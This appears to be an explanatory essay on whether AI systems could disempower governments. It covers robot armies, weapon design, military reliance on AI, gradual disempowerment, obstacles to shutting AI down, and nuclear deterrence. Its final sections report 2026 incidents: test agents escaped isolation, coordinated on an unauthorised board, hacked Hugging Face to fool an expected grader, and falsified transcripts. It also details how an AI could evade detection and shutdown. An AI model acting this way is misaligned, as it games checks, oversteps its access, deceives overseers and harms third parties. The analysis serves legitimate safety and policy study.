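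Robots would also remove a protection that both states and citizens have relied on, the possibility that soldiers will refuse orders. The Soviet coup of August 1991 collapsed partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. A drone with the right instructions would have carried out the order. Whoever controls enough armed machines therefore needs much less loyalty from people.

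Supply is the main difficulty. Russia and Ukraine have each made millions of drones a year, and neither has defeated the other's army with them. People still mostly provide the batteries, ammunition and repairs that drones need, and a captured fleet would stop working within days if those people stopped work or turned against it. If Erdil is right that robots will manage only simple chores by the end of 2027, this route looks weak for an AI acting next year. It will look stronger as armies and companies buy more machines and automate their maintenance.

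### New weapons and the time they take

An AI might instead design a weapon that the army has no defence against. It could use the weapon on the state's forces or threaten to, and a government that believed the threat might give in without a fight. Most public discussion of this route is about engineered diseases. A disease can wreck a state without giving anyone control of it, and it would kill the people who run the power stations the AI depends on. A disease therefore makes more sense as a threat, or for an AI that no longer needs people.

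Eric Xing, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, doubts that an AI could accomplish much with a clever design alone. He told Scripps News that automating this kind of work is like building with Lego without instructions. The pieces have to go together in the right order and under the right conditions, and one mistake can ruin the whole thing. If this were easy, he said, designing drugs would be easy too.

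Xing's point applies to physical work in general. Machining a metal part or growing a laboratory culture takes time, no matter how fast the planner thinks. Suppose a human team needs 12 months to design a weapon and then 20 month-long rounds of testing, for a total of 32 months. An AI that thinks a hundred times faster might finish the design in four days, but the tests would still take 20 months.

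Those who worry about superintelligence reply that a better planner needs fewer tests. If the AI in this example needed only five rounds because it chose its experiments well, the project would take just over five months. Christiano argued to Patel that even a system trained entirely inside a datacentre could be so capable that humans would have very little chance of competing with it. He may be right about research that computers can simulate well. Where nobody has good data to simulate from, the AI would have to learn from tests in the real world, and better planning could not shorten a round of tests that takes a month.

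They also reply that the AI could use other people's labor and equipment. Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, told Scripps News that people already ask AI which laboratory experiments to run, so a smarter system could trick someone into making and releasing a virus. Nate Soares suggested that an AI could work in an automated biological laboratory. These answers address the AI's lack of hands better than its lack of time. The RAND report that the Los Angeles Times describes still pictured humans overseeing and carrying out a biological attack, and every human helper might make mistakes, grow suspicious or tell others.

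Xing's comparison with drugs is weaker than it looks, because a drug company spends much of its time proving that a product is safe and effective in patients, which an attacker would skip. Even so, the physical objection lowers the chance of a takeover by force within a year, the period covered by Christiano's 10% figure. It lowers the chance over ten years much less, because an AI that nobody suspects can wait while people build the factories and robots for their own reasons. It also hardly applies to hacking or persuasion, which require almost no manufacturing.

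### When defence against AI requires AI

An AI would face none of these shortages if the government itself supplied the machines, money and access. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra explains that governments might do so because a state may need AI to protect itself from AI, just as the police need cars to catch criminals who have cars.

This has begun in software, where AI systems can now find so many flaws in important programs that developers have to use AI to find and repair them fast enough. Cotra expects the same pattern elsewhere. If AI makes financial fraud faster and more subtle, auditors may need AI to catch it. If AI produces propaganda that can convince people of almost anything, people may need AI to filter what reaches them. If drones can hunt down anyone anywhere, the police may need drones and automated surveillance to prevent murders. Each step is a reasonable response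 to a real danger, and refusing it leaves the country less safe in the short term.

Rivalry makes it even harder for states to refuse military AI. If one army's AI can detect and answer an attack in seconds, an enemy that waits for a colonel to approve each response will lose. Cotra expects that every military would eventually depend entirely on AI to defend against other countries' AI-run militaries.

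Officials would then have to know whether their AI systems were loyal, and they might have no independent way to find out. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, Christiano predicted that people will soon have to rely on AI to review other AI. Testing is an imperfect way to check loyalty. According to Gibbs, Christiano said in Toronto that AI systems can recognise when somebody is testing them and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants.

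A government in this position could lose power without a military defeat or any identifiable moment of surrender. Its ministers would still give orders, and the AI systems might carry them out for years. By the time the systems ignored an order, such as an instruction to shut down, the government might have no human force able to take over.

For this to happen, the systems would have to be disloyal in a way that repeated use doesn't reveal. They could also be loyal to somebody other than the government, such as the company that trained them. If only one country's systems stopped obeying, that country's allies and rivals would still have their own forces. Cotra considers a worse case, which also occurs in the scenario *AI 2027*, in which the AI systems running the American and Chinese militaries cooperate against both governments even though the systems' goals differ. She thinks this is possible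 because developers are likely to train all these systems in broadly similar ways. This cooperation is the least certain part of the argument, because the systems would have to find each other, communicate across two of the most closely guarded networks in the world and make a bargain that neither side could enforce.

Slow adoption would also delay the danger, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but defence ministries have not been especially slow. In *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*, Dean Ball told Mounk that Anthropic signed a contract with the US Department of Defense in June 2024 for classified use of its model Claude, including in intelligence analysis and active combat operations. The Trump administration expanded the contract in July 2025. Officials later objected to Anthropic's limits on mass domestic surveillance and on weapons that choose and kill targets with no human involved.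 When Anthropic refused to lift those limits, Ball said, the department dropped the company as a contractor and labelled Claude a supply chain risk.

A major military was using a commercial model in some of its most sensitive work within about two years of signing a contract. It was also able to drop the supplier, which a wholly dependent military could not have done. Cotra notes that the leading companies have stayed within a few months of one another and that ChatGPT and Claude are fairly interchangeable, which makes a supplier easier to replace. She also warns that in an intelligence explosion, a lead of a few months would become a huge gap in ability. If one company's AI could defeat all the others, the military would have no alternative supplier, and people might have to rely on that same AI to protect them from it.

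### A strong state with powerless citizens

AI could also take power from the people a government is supposed to serve while making the government itself stronger. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen without a sudden jump in AI's abilities or an AI plotting to seize power. It argues that institutions serve people as well as they do partly because of votes and consumer choices, but also because they need people to do the work. Kulveit and colleagues think this need is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

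A government needs soldiers to defend it, officials to run it and workers to pay taxes. If it treats them badly enough, they can strike, emigrate, refuse to fight or stop paying. This gives ordinary people some influence between elections, and even in countries that don't hold them. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and household spending makes up around 70% of the economy, so a government that ruined its people would also damage the economy that funds it.

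AI could remove a state's need for its citizens one job at a time. Competition would push companies to replace people with AI, and so would the law, because employing people involves income tax, minimum wages and safety rules, while AI systems have few equivalent costs. Young people who expect AI to take over a profession may not train for it, so human skills could decline even before AI can do the work well enough. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to keep its citizens represented.

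Many citizens would want to stop this, and they could vote to do so while they still have influence. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies growing rich from AI would spend some of their money on shaping laws and public opinion, helping them grow richer still. A state might also use AI to influence what people believe, making it harder for them to organise. As people lost influence, they would become less able to prevent further losses.

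A state at the end of this process would keep everything that a defeated state loses. Machines could do its fighting and policing, and a few large companies could supply its revenue. It would know more about its citizens than any earlier government and need their cooperation less. It could enforce any order within its borders. It would therefore not meet the definition of a disempowered government, although its citizens might have no way to influence it. The researcher Rose Hadshar expects something similar if a small elite gains control of very powerful AI. According to a summary by Zershaaneh Qureshi, she thinks laws, elections and the threat of strikes could remain on paper but stop working once the elite no longer needs people even for its largest projects.

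Those in charge might not stay in charge for long. Kulveit and colleagues think much of their power could pass to the AI systems themselves, which would work too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to supervise closely. David Duvenaud, a co-author, compared this to English history in an interview with Robert Wiblin. The aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections, but mostly missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution. Kings who had once held absolute power became figureheads. A president could likewise end up signing documents while automated systems made the important decisions.

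Making each AI system obey its developer would not prevent this, because it can happen without any AI misbehaving. Stephen Casper, who is about to become a professor at the Harvard Kennedy School, told Shapira in *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE* that he would even like to halt research on making superintelligent systems follow their creators' goals. He worries less about extinction from rogue superintelligence than about a handful of companies using powerful AI to enfeeble the public, so he favours taxing and regulating those companies.

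Oil states offer some support for the idea that governments answer to people because they need them. Several governments that live on oil revenue collect little tax from their citizens and allow them little say. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one afterwards, so established institutions can survive a change in the government's source of revenue. Pensioners also complicate the idea, because most of them neither work nor fight, yet politicians court them for their votes. Their position still depends on a society full of workers who expect to grow old themselves, though, and no democracy has yet had to survive in a country where hardly anyone's work was needed.

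## Could a government stop it by force?

However well an AI can hack or persuade, it runs on chips in buildings on some state's territory. The company that trained it has an address, and its executives can go to prison. Many people therefore think a government could stop it by sending in the police or the army. If a foreign state used AI to threaten a nuclear power, that country could threaten to retaliate. Both arguments are strong, but they depend on conditions that may not hold.

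### What police and soldiers can do

A host state, meaning one with legal and physical power over a frontier AI company, can order the company to switch off its models. If the company refuses, police can occupy its datacentres, turn off the machines by hand and arrest the people in charge. Arrests are probably the least useful of these measures, because they don't stop a running system and the arrested engineers may be the people who know which machines it is on.

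An AI would find it hard to disable a state's weapons before the state could use them. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (2026), Jake Steckler, a former company commander in the US military, says he was responsible for about $400 million worth of attack helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. He says a swarm of AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. People guard and operate most American military equipment, and it generally has no internet connection. Even the drones need someone to switch them on or load them onto a catapult. He doubts this will change quickly, given that the military used 8-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command systems until 2019.

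Steckler's argument about a fight between today's army and an AI is convincing, but an army needs an order before it fights. Steckler himself lists threatening or persuading leaders to stand their forces down as one way an AI might win.

Governments can act very fast once the order is given. On 11 September 2001, American air traffic controllers landed about 4,500 aircraft within a few hours of an official's order. This was possible because everyone could see the danger on television, one person could decide, the controllers knew where the planes were, and the country could live without flights for a few days. Stopping a dangerous AI by force requires the same four conditions. Somebody has to notice the danger early, an official has to decide in time, the system has to run in places that the authorities know about and can reach, and the country has to be able to cope with the disruption.

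### Finding the right switch

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University, concludes that if US officials decided tomorrow to stop an escaped AI by cutting its electricity, they could not do so quickly within the law. It treats a power cut as the last of six steps, each of which could fail.

| Step | Who would take it | Why it might fail |
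|---|---|---|
| Detect what the AI is doing | Developer, or the firm using the model | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| Cut its network access and cancel its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The AI has accounts that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines the developer doesn't control |
| Shut down the datacentre | Its operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
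| Force network firms to disconnect it | Firms that carry its internet traffic | One missed connection may be enough, and the law is untested or unsuitable |
| Cut power from the grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the AI uses computers abroad |

Some of these obstacles matter less if the state uses force. In two recent events, on-site power kept datacentres running after they lost their connection to the grid, but soldiers inside the building could turn off the generators too. Legal doubts would also matter less in a grave emergency. Colgan and colleagues accept that officials facing a threat to civilisation might quickly disregard the legal obstacles, so they consider a moderately dangerous system instead.

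In their main example, a mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it in a rented part of a datacentre. Over several weeks, the AI breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities. It creates extra credentials for itself and collects money disguised as consulting fees. The firm notices nothing wrong because the AI feeds it false logs. The developer can't intervene because the licence gives it no control over the adapted system or the machines running it.

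The AI in this story only has to look like a paying customer for a few weeks, during which no one has a reason to call the police. Such systems may also be hard to find. Running a model takes less computing power than training it, so the places that could run a dangerous one are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have made it. Colgan and colleagues concede that shutting an AI down is unlikely to work if it can move to new machines faster than the authorities can find it and issue an order.

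But the AI would lose capacity even if some copies escaped a shutdown. Suppose a million copies are running, split equally among 20 large sites, and the government closes 19 of them. The remaining 50,000 copies could still do dangerous hacking, but the AI has lost 95% of its capacity to work, and any copies that try to regain it by renting or stealing chips risk drawing attention. Seizing the largest sites can therefore be worthwhile even when some copies keep running.

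### Christiano's reasons for doubt

Christiano gives several reasons why shutting AI down is harder than it sounds, and they are not equally strong.

He told Patel that risk assessment and governance are probably not mature enough to detect when things start to go wrong. People have caught AI agents misbehaving several times, but those incidents can't show how many others went unnoticed. Colgan and colleagues report signs that agents under test can evade monitoring, and say agents have already acquired and used accounts that their operators didn't know about. This is a strong reason, because no forceful measure can begin until somebody notices a problem.

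Even a government that noticed the threat might have little time to act. According to Gibbs, Christiano described AI going from fairly moderate effects to "superhuman" ability in just a few months, and said "we may already be in the regime where our brakes are not good enough". On that timeline, a court case lasting a few weeks could use up much of the time available. But the timeline depends on an intelligence explosion. If Erdil is right that one is unlikely in the next three years, officials will probably see smaller failures first and can practise responding to them.

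According to BetaKit, Christiano thinks people might struggle to agree on a shutdown, particularly if the AI was disrupting their attempts to coordinate. This is a serious difficulty for a decision that needs broad agreement, but less so for an order that one official can give and a few hundred soldiers can carry out, provided the soldiers trust that the order is real.

A major point of disagreement is how much the obstacles add up. Steckler argues that an AI could get past any single barrier to a takeover but would probably fail because there are so many. Colgan and colleagues point out that the failures in a shutdown are correlated. An AI skilled at deception could hide what it is doing, turn the company's monitoring against the company and keep officials arguing about whether they had lost control. An AI with a 50% chance of overcoming each of five unrelated obstacles would overcome all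 five about 3% of the time. If the same skill at deception decided all five, its chance would be close to 50%.

Both arguments have merit, but they apply to different tasks. Deception can delay a shutdown at every stage, so failures at different stages probably do occur together. It helps much less with flying a helicopter without a crew. An AI might therefore be able to delay a shutdown long before it could defeat an army, and delay might be all it needed at first.

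Cost is another reason for doubt. Christiano told Patel that slowing down in the middle of rapid progress would be "very costly and painful". Mowshowitz, summarising the interview, adds that a company might not be able to afford to undo an incident in which AI agents had taken over its systems. But a government can bear losses that would bankrupt a company. In 2020 governments closed much of their economies for weeks because of COVID-19. The cost of a shutdown will rise as hospitals, banks and armies come to depend on AI, so a state that waits for clearer evidence may lose more when it acts.

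Christiano said in Toronto that AI developers excuse themselves by saying that someone else will build the technology if they don't. That explains why companies might not stop voluntarily, but it is a weak argument against force at home, since a government can stop all the companies in its territory at once. The argument is much stronger when a foreign rival is involved. Christiano thinks one of the most likely routes to disaster is that the United States decides further development is unsafe after an adversary has obtained the key technology. American police can't switch off a stolen model in another country, and stopping at home would leave the rival to continue alone.

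Stealing a model may not be very hard for a state. To Mowshowitz, it seems impossible to protect the weights of a model that runs on a large share of the world's chips through three big cloud companies. He thinks a model that a company keeps to itself has "at least some chance" of staying secure. A rival government that stole a model might recognise the danger and stop. But once a foreign state has the weights, the host state can no longer end the danger by using force at home alone. It would also need the foreign state's agreement or an attack abroad, such as sabotage.

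### What nuclear weapons are for

Nuclear weapons would do little against an AI inside the government's own country. A nuclear threat works on an opponent who has something to lose, such as a capital city. An AI that had copied itself around the country might have nothing the government could destroy without also killing its own citizens. Conventional bombs or soldiers could disable a known datacentre just as well as a nuclear weapon.

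Nuclear weapons matter much more if a foreign state is using AI. A second-strike force is a set of nuclear weapons that can survive a surprise attack and still devastate the attacker. If a country has one, attacking it with nuclear weapons is close to suicide. Goldstein and Salib (2025) write in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that this threat of retaliation was central to keeping the United States and the Soviet Union out of total war.

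Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that superintelligence would give a military advantage "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". Amadori and colleagues quote him as saying that a lead of only months could be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion, and that the side in the lead could destroy a rival's military power without significant casualties. He suggested that better sensors could find mobile launchers and even the quietest submarines, that better targeting could improve missile defence, and that robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

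*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) likewise argues that a large lead could make a disarming first strike possible. Such a strike could start and end a war between great powers within hours, because the victim would have no way to retaliate.

The most detailed reply comes from Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official. They wrote "The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?" for Foreign Affairs in 2025, and Luisa Rodriguez (2026) interviewed them about it for the podcast of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Winter-Levy and Lalwani consider three things an attacker could do: destroy the other side's weapons before launch, block the launch order, or shoot the missiles down in flight.

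### Finding the submarines and launchers

To disarm a rival like Russia or China, an attacker would have to find its submarines and its road-mobile launchers, which are large trucks carrying nuclear missiles. AI could plausibly help with both. It could help find submarines by combining sonar readings, measurements of the tiny disturbances they cause in the Earth's magnetic field, and satellite images of their faint wakes. On land, American satellites and aircraft probably already collect more data than human analysts can study, and photographs of Chinese launchers on parade could help train a system to recognise them.

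The sea is harder to search. Radar barely works in seawater, and the search covers tens of millions of square miles. Submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. The other side could also interfere by playing recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers or sabotaging the sensors. Winter-Levy cites an analysis by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable second-strike force for at least 20 years.

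Launchers are easier to look for, but their owners can protect them cheaply by hanging netting over roads, building dummy trucks or moving the real ones on cloudy nights. Because these methods require little technology, a country can be well behind in AI and still keep its weapons hidden. Lalwani cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that AI could help defenders design better deceptions as well as help attackers see through them. Geist also suggests that some of these search problems may be too hard to compute even for extremely advanced AI, though Winter-Levy isn't sure he would make that claim.

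The other side has some historical support, because a country can gain a large lead in detection and keep it for years. From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. But even then the navy could not have counted on finding every submarine at once, and Winter-Levy says a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads.

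### Shooting down what is left

Missile defence would have to stop any warheads that survived a surprise attack. Suppose a country has 300 warheads and the attack destroys 90% of them. It fires the remaining 30 back. If the attacker's defences stop 90% of those, three still get through, even though the attacker has destroyed or intercepted 99% of the original arsenal.

An average doesn't show how likely it is that at least one warhead gets through. If the defence stops each warhead with probability *p*, independently of the others, it stops all *n* of them with probability *pⁿ*. The table gives this probability for 30 warheads and for 200, the number that one fully loaded submarine might carry.

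| Share of warheads stopped | 30 fired: average that arrive | 30 fired: chance that none arrives | 200 fired: average that arrive | 200 fired: chance that none arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3 | 4% | 20 | almost 0% |
| 99% | 0.3 | 74% | 2 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.03 | 97% | 0.2 | 82% |

A defence that stops 99% of warheads would still leave the attacker with about a one-in-four chance of losing a city if all 30 surviving warheads were launched. To be 99% sure of losing no cities, the attacker would need a defence that misses only about one warhead in 3,000.

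The attacker also could not be sure how good its defence was, because nobody can test one against a real nuclear attack. Suppose an AI reports that the system stops 99.9% of warheads, but there is a one-in-ten chance that enemy decoys will reduce this to 90%. The chance that at least one of the 30 warheads arrives then rises from 3% to about 12%. Lalwani asks whether a president would trust an AI that claimed to know with certainty where all of China's weapons were. Even a president who trusted it might hesitate to attack, because an error could destroy several cities.

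Real missile defences fall far short of these figures. They have less than half an hour to track missiles that travel at 20 times the speed of sound and to tell warheads from decoys, which usually cost less than the interceptors. Winter-Levy says the United States is considering spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on defences that might stop North Korea's missiles but not an arsenal the size of Russia's. Aschenbrenner's robot factories could change the cost, but a rival would probably see thousands of interceptors being built and could respond. It could also avoid the defences by smuggling in a bomb or sending one underwater. Russia is developing a nuclear-powered torpedo for this purpose.

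Strategists disagree about how close to perfect the attack would have to be. Most academics think losing even a few cities would be so terrible that destroying 90% of an enemy's arsenal gains little. US policy has long put more weight on limiting the damage, since losing two cities is much less bad than losing 20. If a leader takes the second view, AI could weaken deterrence well before it made a perfect attack possible. The leader might make bolder threats, and a rival who believed them might give way.

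### Silencing the command system

An attacker that could stop the order to fire might not need to find every missile. Lalwani and Winter-Levy think hacking is the most plausible way for AI to help an attacker do this, and the hardest to assess. AI-assisted hackers might blind early-warning satellites or block messages between a government and its forces. Even a delay of a few hours could give the attacker time to find more launchers.

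Governments have prepared for decades for attacks on their leaders and command systems. American nuclear command relies on more than 150 systems, and some countries have command bunkers 700 metres underground. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may order a launch. The captain opens it if the country appears to have been destroyed. During the Cold War the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to retaliate automatically if an attack killed its leaders. An attacker would have to defeat all such arrangements without testing its software on the real networks, because the victim might mistake a test for the start of a war.

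### If the lead came suddenly

All these defences assume that the weaker side has time to respond. Winter-Levy says the danger depends on whether AI gives one side an advantage faster than the other can adapt. Rivals will notice if a country fills the ocean with sensors, but if it gets much better at interpreting the satellite images it already has, they may not know that their launchers have become easier to find.

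This is the best argument for Aschenbrenner's claim, and Lalwani accepts that very fast progress could change the conclusion. But the leading state's generals would have to test the new capability and plan a strike involving thousands of steps, in secret and within the few months before the rival noticed or caught up. Its leaders would also have to be willing to strike. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years after 1945 and didn't use them to disarm the Soviet Union. Leaders who believe that coming second means losing everything might be less restrained. Rivals who feared this could take risky precautions, such as letting junior officers order a launch, which would strengthen deterrence but make an accidental war more likely.

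Nuclear weapons also leave open other ways to disempower a government. Winter-Levy notes that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic power and still can't force it to give way on matters it cares about. He says sanctions, hacking and propaganda have a very mixed record against nuclear powers. However, that record comes from operations run by people against targets that knew who was pressuring them. A government can't credibly threaten nuclear war over a gradual loss of control that it hasn't detected or can't trace to anyone.

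For now, no rival is likely to disarm a major nuclear power, and no AI company could defend a building against an army. That gives a government strong protection if it recognises the danger while it can still reach the system and accepts the losses that stopping it would bring. Much of the disagreement between Christiano and sceptics such as Steckler is about whether a government would get enough warning and whether its leaders would be willing to act on it.

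## What have AI systems done so far that bears on the argument?

Nobody has reported an AI system trying to overthrow a government. But in 2026, AI agents broke into several real organisations without any person telling them to, and AI models completed long attacks on simulated networks in controlled tests. The tests are the better guide to ability, because the testers set the conditions and counted the successes. The intrusions are more useful for learning how agents behave in situations nobody planned and how quickly people notice.

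### Tests of hacking ability

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, uses a simulation called The Last Ones to test whether a model can carry out an entire cyberattack. The attack on a company's network takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete it. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish. According to a summary in AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, so the seven failed attempts averaged about 18. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

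A later checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 2 of 10, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Ten attempts are too few to rank these models. A model that succeeds 45% of the time would finish three or fewer of ten attempts about a quarter of the time, and six or more about as often, so the apparent doubling could be luck. The longer trend is much harder to explain by luck. Before April 2025, no model could solve any of the expert-level puzzles in AISI's set of shorter hacking tests, but Mythos Preview solved 73% of them.

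Nobody was defending the simulated network. In a real company, security staff might spot the intruder at the fifth step and cut it off. Defenders matter even more when an attacker can try again. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and a failure has no consequences, five attempts give an 83% chance that at least one succeeds. If the first failure leads the staff to close the hole, the attacker's overall chance may stay close to 30%.

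In September AISI reported on whether a model would attack targets that nobody had asked it to attack. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra dealt with simulated maintainers of freely available software. A supply chain attack tampers with software that other people will install, so that the damage spreads to them. A pre-release version of Astra completed such an attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

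AISI's tests used only simulated targets, and OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous activity, were switched off. Customers therefore use a safer system than the one AISI tested. But a company's own researchers sometimes run models without those filters, and a thief who stole the weights could do the same, so the unfiltered result is more relevant to the disempowerment argument.

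OpenAI rates Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, a level that none of its earlier models had reached. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this means that with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI defines the level and decides when a model has reached it, but there is also some outside evidence. The security firm Irregular gave Astra objectives to achieve against current commercial software and hardware, with no planted flaws. Irregular reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model improved substantially on easy, medium and hard challenges but solved none at the top level, Elite.

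Astra therefore still has limits. It is hard to say whether it could break into a government's most sensitive networks, because some are well isolated but run old, custom-built software that is difficult to update.

### The claim about classified systems

On 11 June 2026 Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours". He said General Joshua Rudd, who heads the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command, had told him this. If it were literally true, it would be the strongest piece of evidence for the argument, because a state that can't keep an AI out of its classified systems can't fully trust its own orders or intelligence.

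The hearing was a poor place to test the claim. It was a session on innovation and affordability, and the official page, Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026), lists four witnesses from a trade association, two think tanks and the AI Now Institute. None were from the NSA or Anthropic. Warner also had a reason to pick a striking example, because he was arguing that companies should have to submit advanced models for testing before release.

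An unnamed US official gave a more modest account in the Associated Press's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested Mythos together under Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to the model to find and fix flaws in important software. The official said that Mythos identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment, and The Next Web (2026) points out that this account also relies on a single anonymous source.

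Shashank Joshi, who quoted Warner in The Economist, later said he should have added caveats. According to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*, Joshi thought the quote should not be taken literally, since the result surely depended on using Mythos with other tools under very specific conditions.

Several security experts also think the claim is overstated. In *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (IANS, 2026), Jake Williams, an adviser to the security research firm, says attackers must get onto a classified network before they can exploit anything, and there are very few ways to do that. His colleague Adrian Sanabria says Mythos has needed an expert to direct it towards serious flaws, and that he has seen no evidence to the contrary.

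Williams is right about outside attackers. His point is less reassuring about an AI the government has installed on its own classified networks, as the Pentagon did with Claude. Sanabria's point was reasonable in June, but it was soon outdated as a general claim about AI. In July, OpenAI's agents found and used previously unknown flaws without human direction.

More than 100 security experts and executives also wrote to the Trump administration that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They were asking the government to lift a restriction on the models, so they had some reason to play down the models' abilities. But if they are right, other models, including some that anyone can download, may soon be able to do what Mythos did in the NSA's test.

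### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented real event is the July intrusion into Hugging Face. OpenAI published a technical report on it on 26 August. On the same day, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which gives the results of six days' work at OpenAI's offices.

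OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must exploit a given software flaw and retrieve a "flag", data that proves it succeeded. The agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards and an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and to work with other agents. The research model did most of the damage. OpenAI meant to keep the agents separate from one another and from the internet.

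Some of the tasks were impossible because the flaw in question could not be exploited, which the test's designers had not realised. Agents given these tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and in doing so they found traces of one another. They set up a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and roughly 1,200 agents used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, and submitting it would have earned them a pass. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded from it that a grader would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained the flag improperly. OpenAI ran no such check. The agents spent the next several days trying to fool the grader they expected, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for records of how it worked.

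About 700 agents took part in the attack. In less than 13 hours, they went from running commands on one of Hugging Face's machines to having administrator-level access to several groups of machines. They ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

For the argument about governments, how the agents worked together matters more than the damage. One agent organised much of the early work, and Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Agents that took its assignments often passed parts of them to others. Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing, because the results would help the rest. "Recruiters" pressed agents that were running out of budget to volunteer. The agents also had rules for reserving and vetoing work, though these sometimes broke down into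 conflict.

Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon joined it. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group. At least one agent concluded that the activity was malicious and stayed out.

The agents also tried to falsify the record. In 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found commands that had not run as shown. The trials were small, and in every case the researchers saw, the agents' stated purpose was to deceive the automated grader, not a person. The researchers could not rule out having missed subtler examples.

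All of this comes from an investigation with limits. OpenAI set the dates it covered and could remove anything that was not public. There was so much material that the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. They also admit that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in affected some of their drafting decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Their counts are approximate, but the main course of events is more certain because OpenAI's report gives the same outline.

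### How long it took people to notice

OpenAI's report gives an unusually full record of how one of the leading AI companies handled its own warnings.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | One agent tried to get around a block on internet access to finish a spreadsheet task. Others began leaving notes for one another | The report describes no response |
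| 26 May | Several reached the internet | Around this time an internal team saw an agent using the message board and the internet |
| 26–27 June | They gained administrator control of an internal server | An alert led staff to the message board. The on-call team advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 4–5 July | Their heavy use made the server fail | OpenAI took it offline and blocked the routes it knew about |
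| 7–9 July | They built a new message board and found new ways onto the internet | OpenAI had restarted its cyber tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | They broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July and announced the breach on 16 July |
| 19–20 July | They gained control of parts of OpenAI's own research systems | An alert led OpenAI to stop the tests and connect them with the breach |

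OpenAI staff had seen the message board in May and again in June, but when the company responded to the server failure in July, the leaders in charge of incidents still did not understand what the board was or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) both emphasise these missed signals. OpenAI took twelve days after the agents reached the internet in July to connect them with the attack. By then the victim had ended the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible.

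This supports Christiano's doubt that anyone would notice in time. These agents were not especially secretive towards people. They left tens of thousands of messages on a company server, set off alarms and crashed the machine they were using. But OpenAI still restarted the tests.

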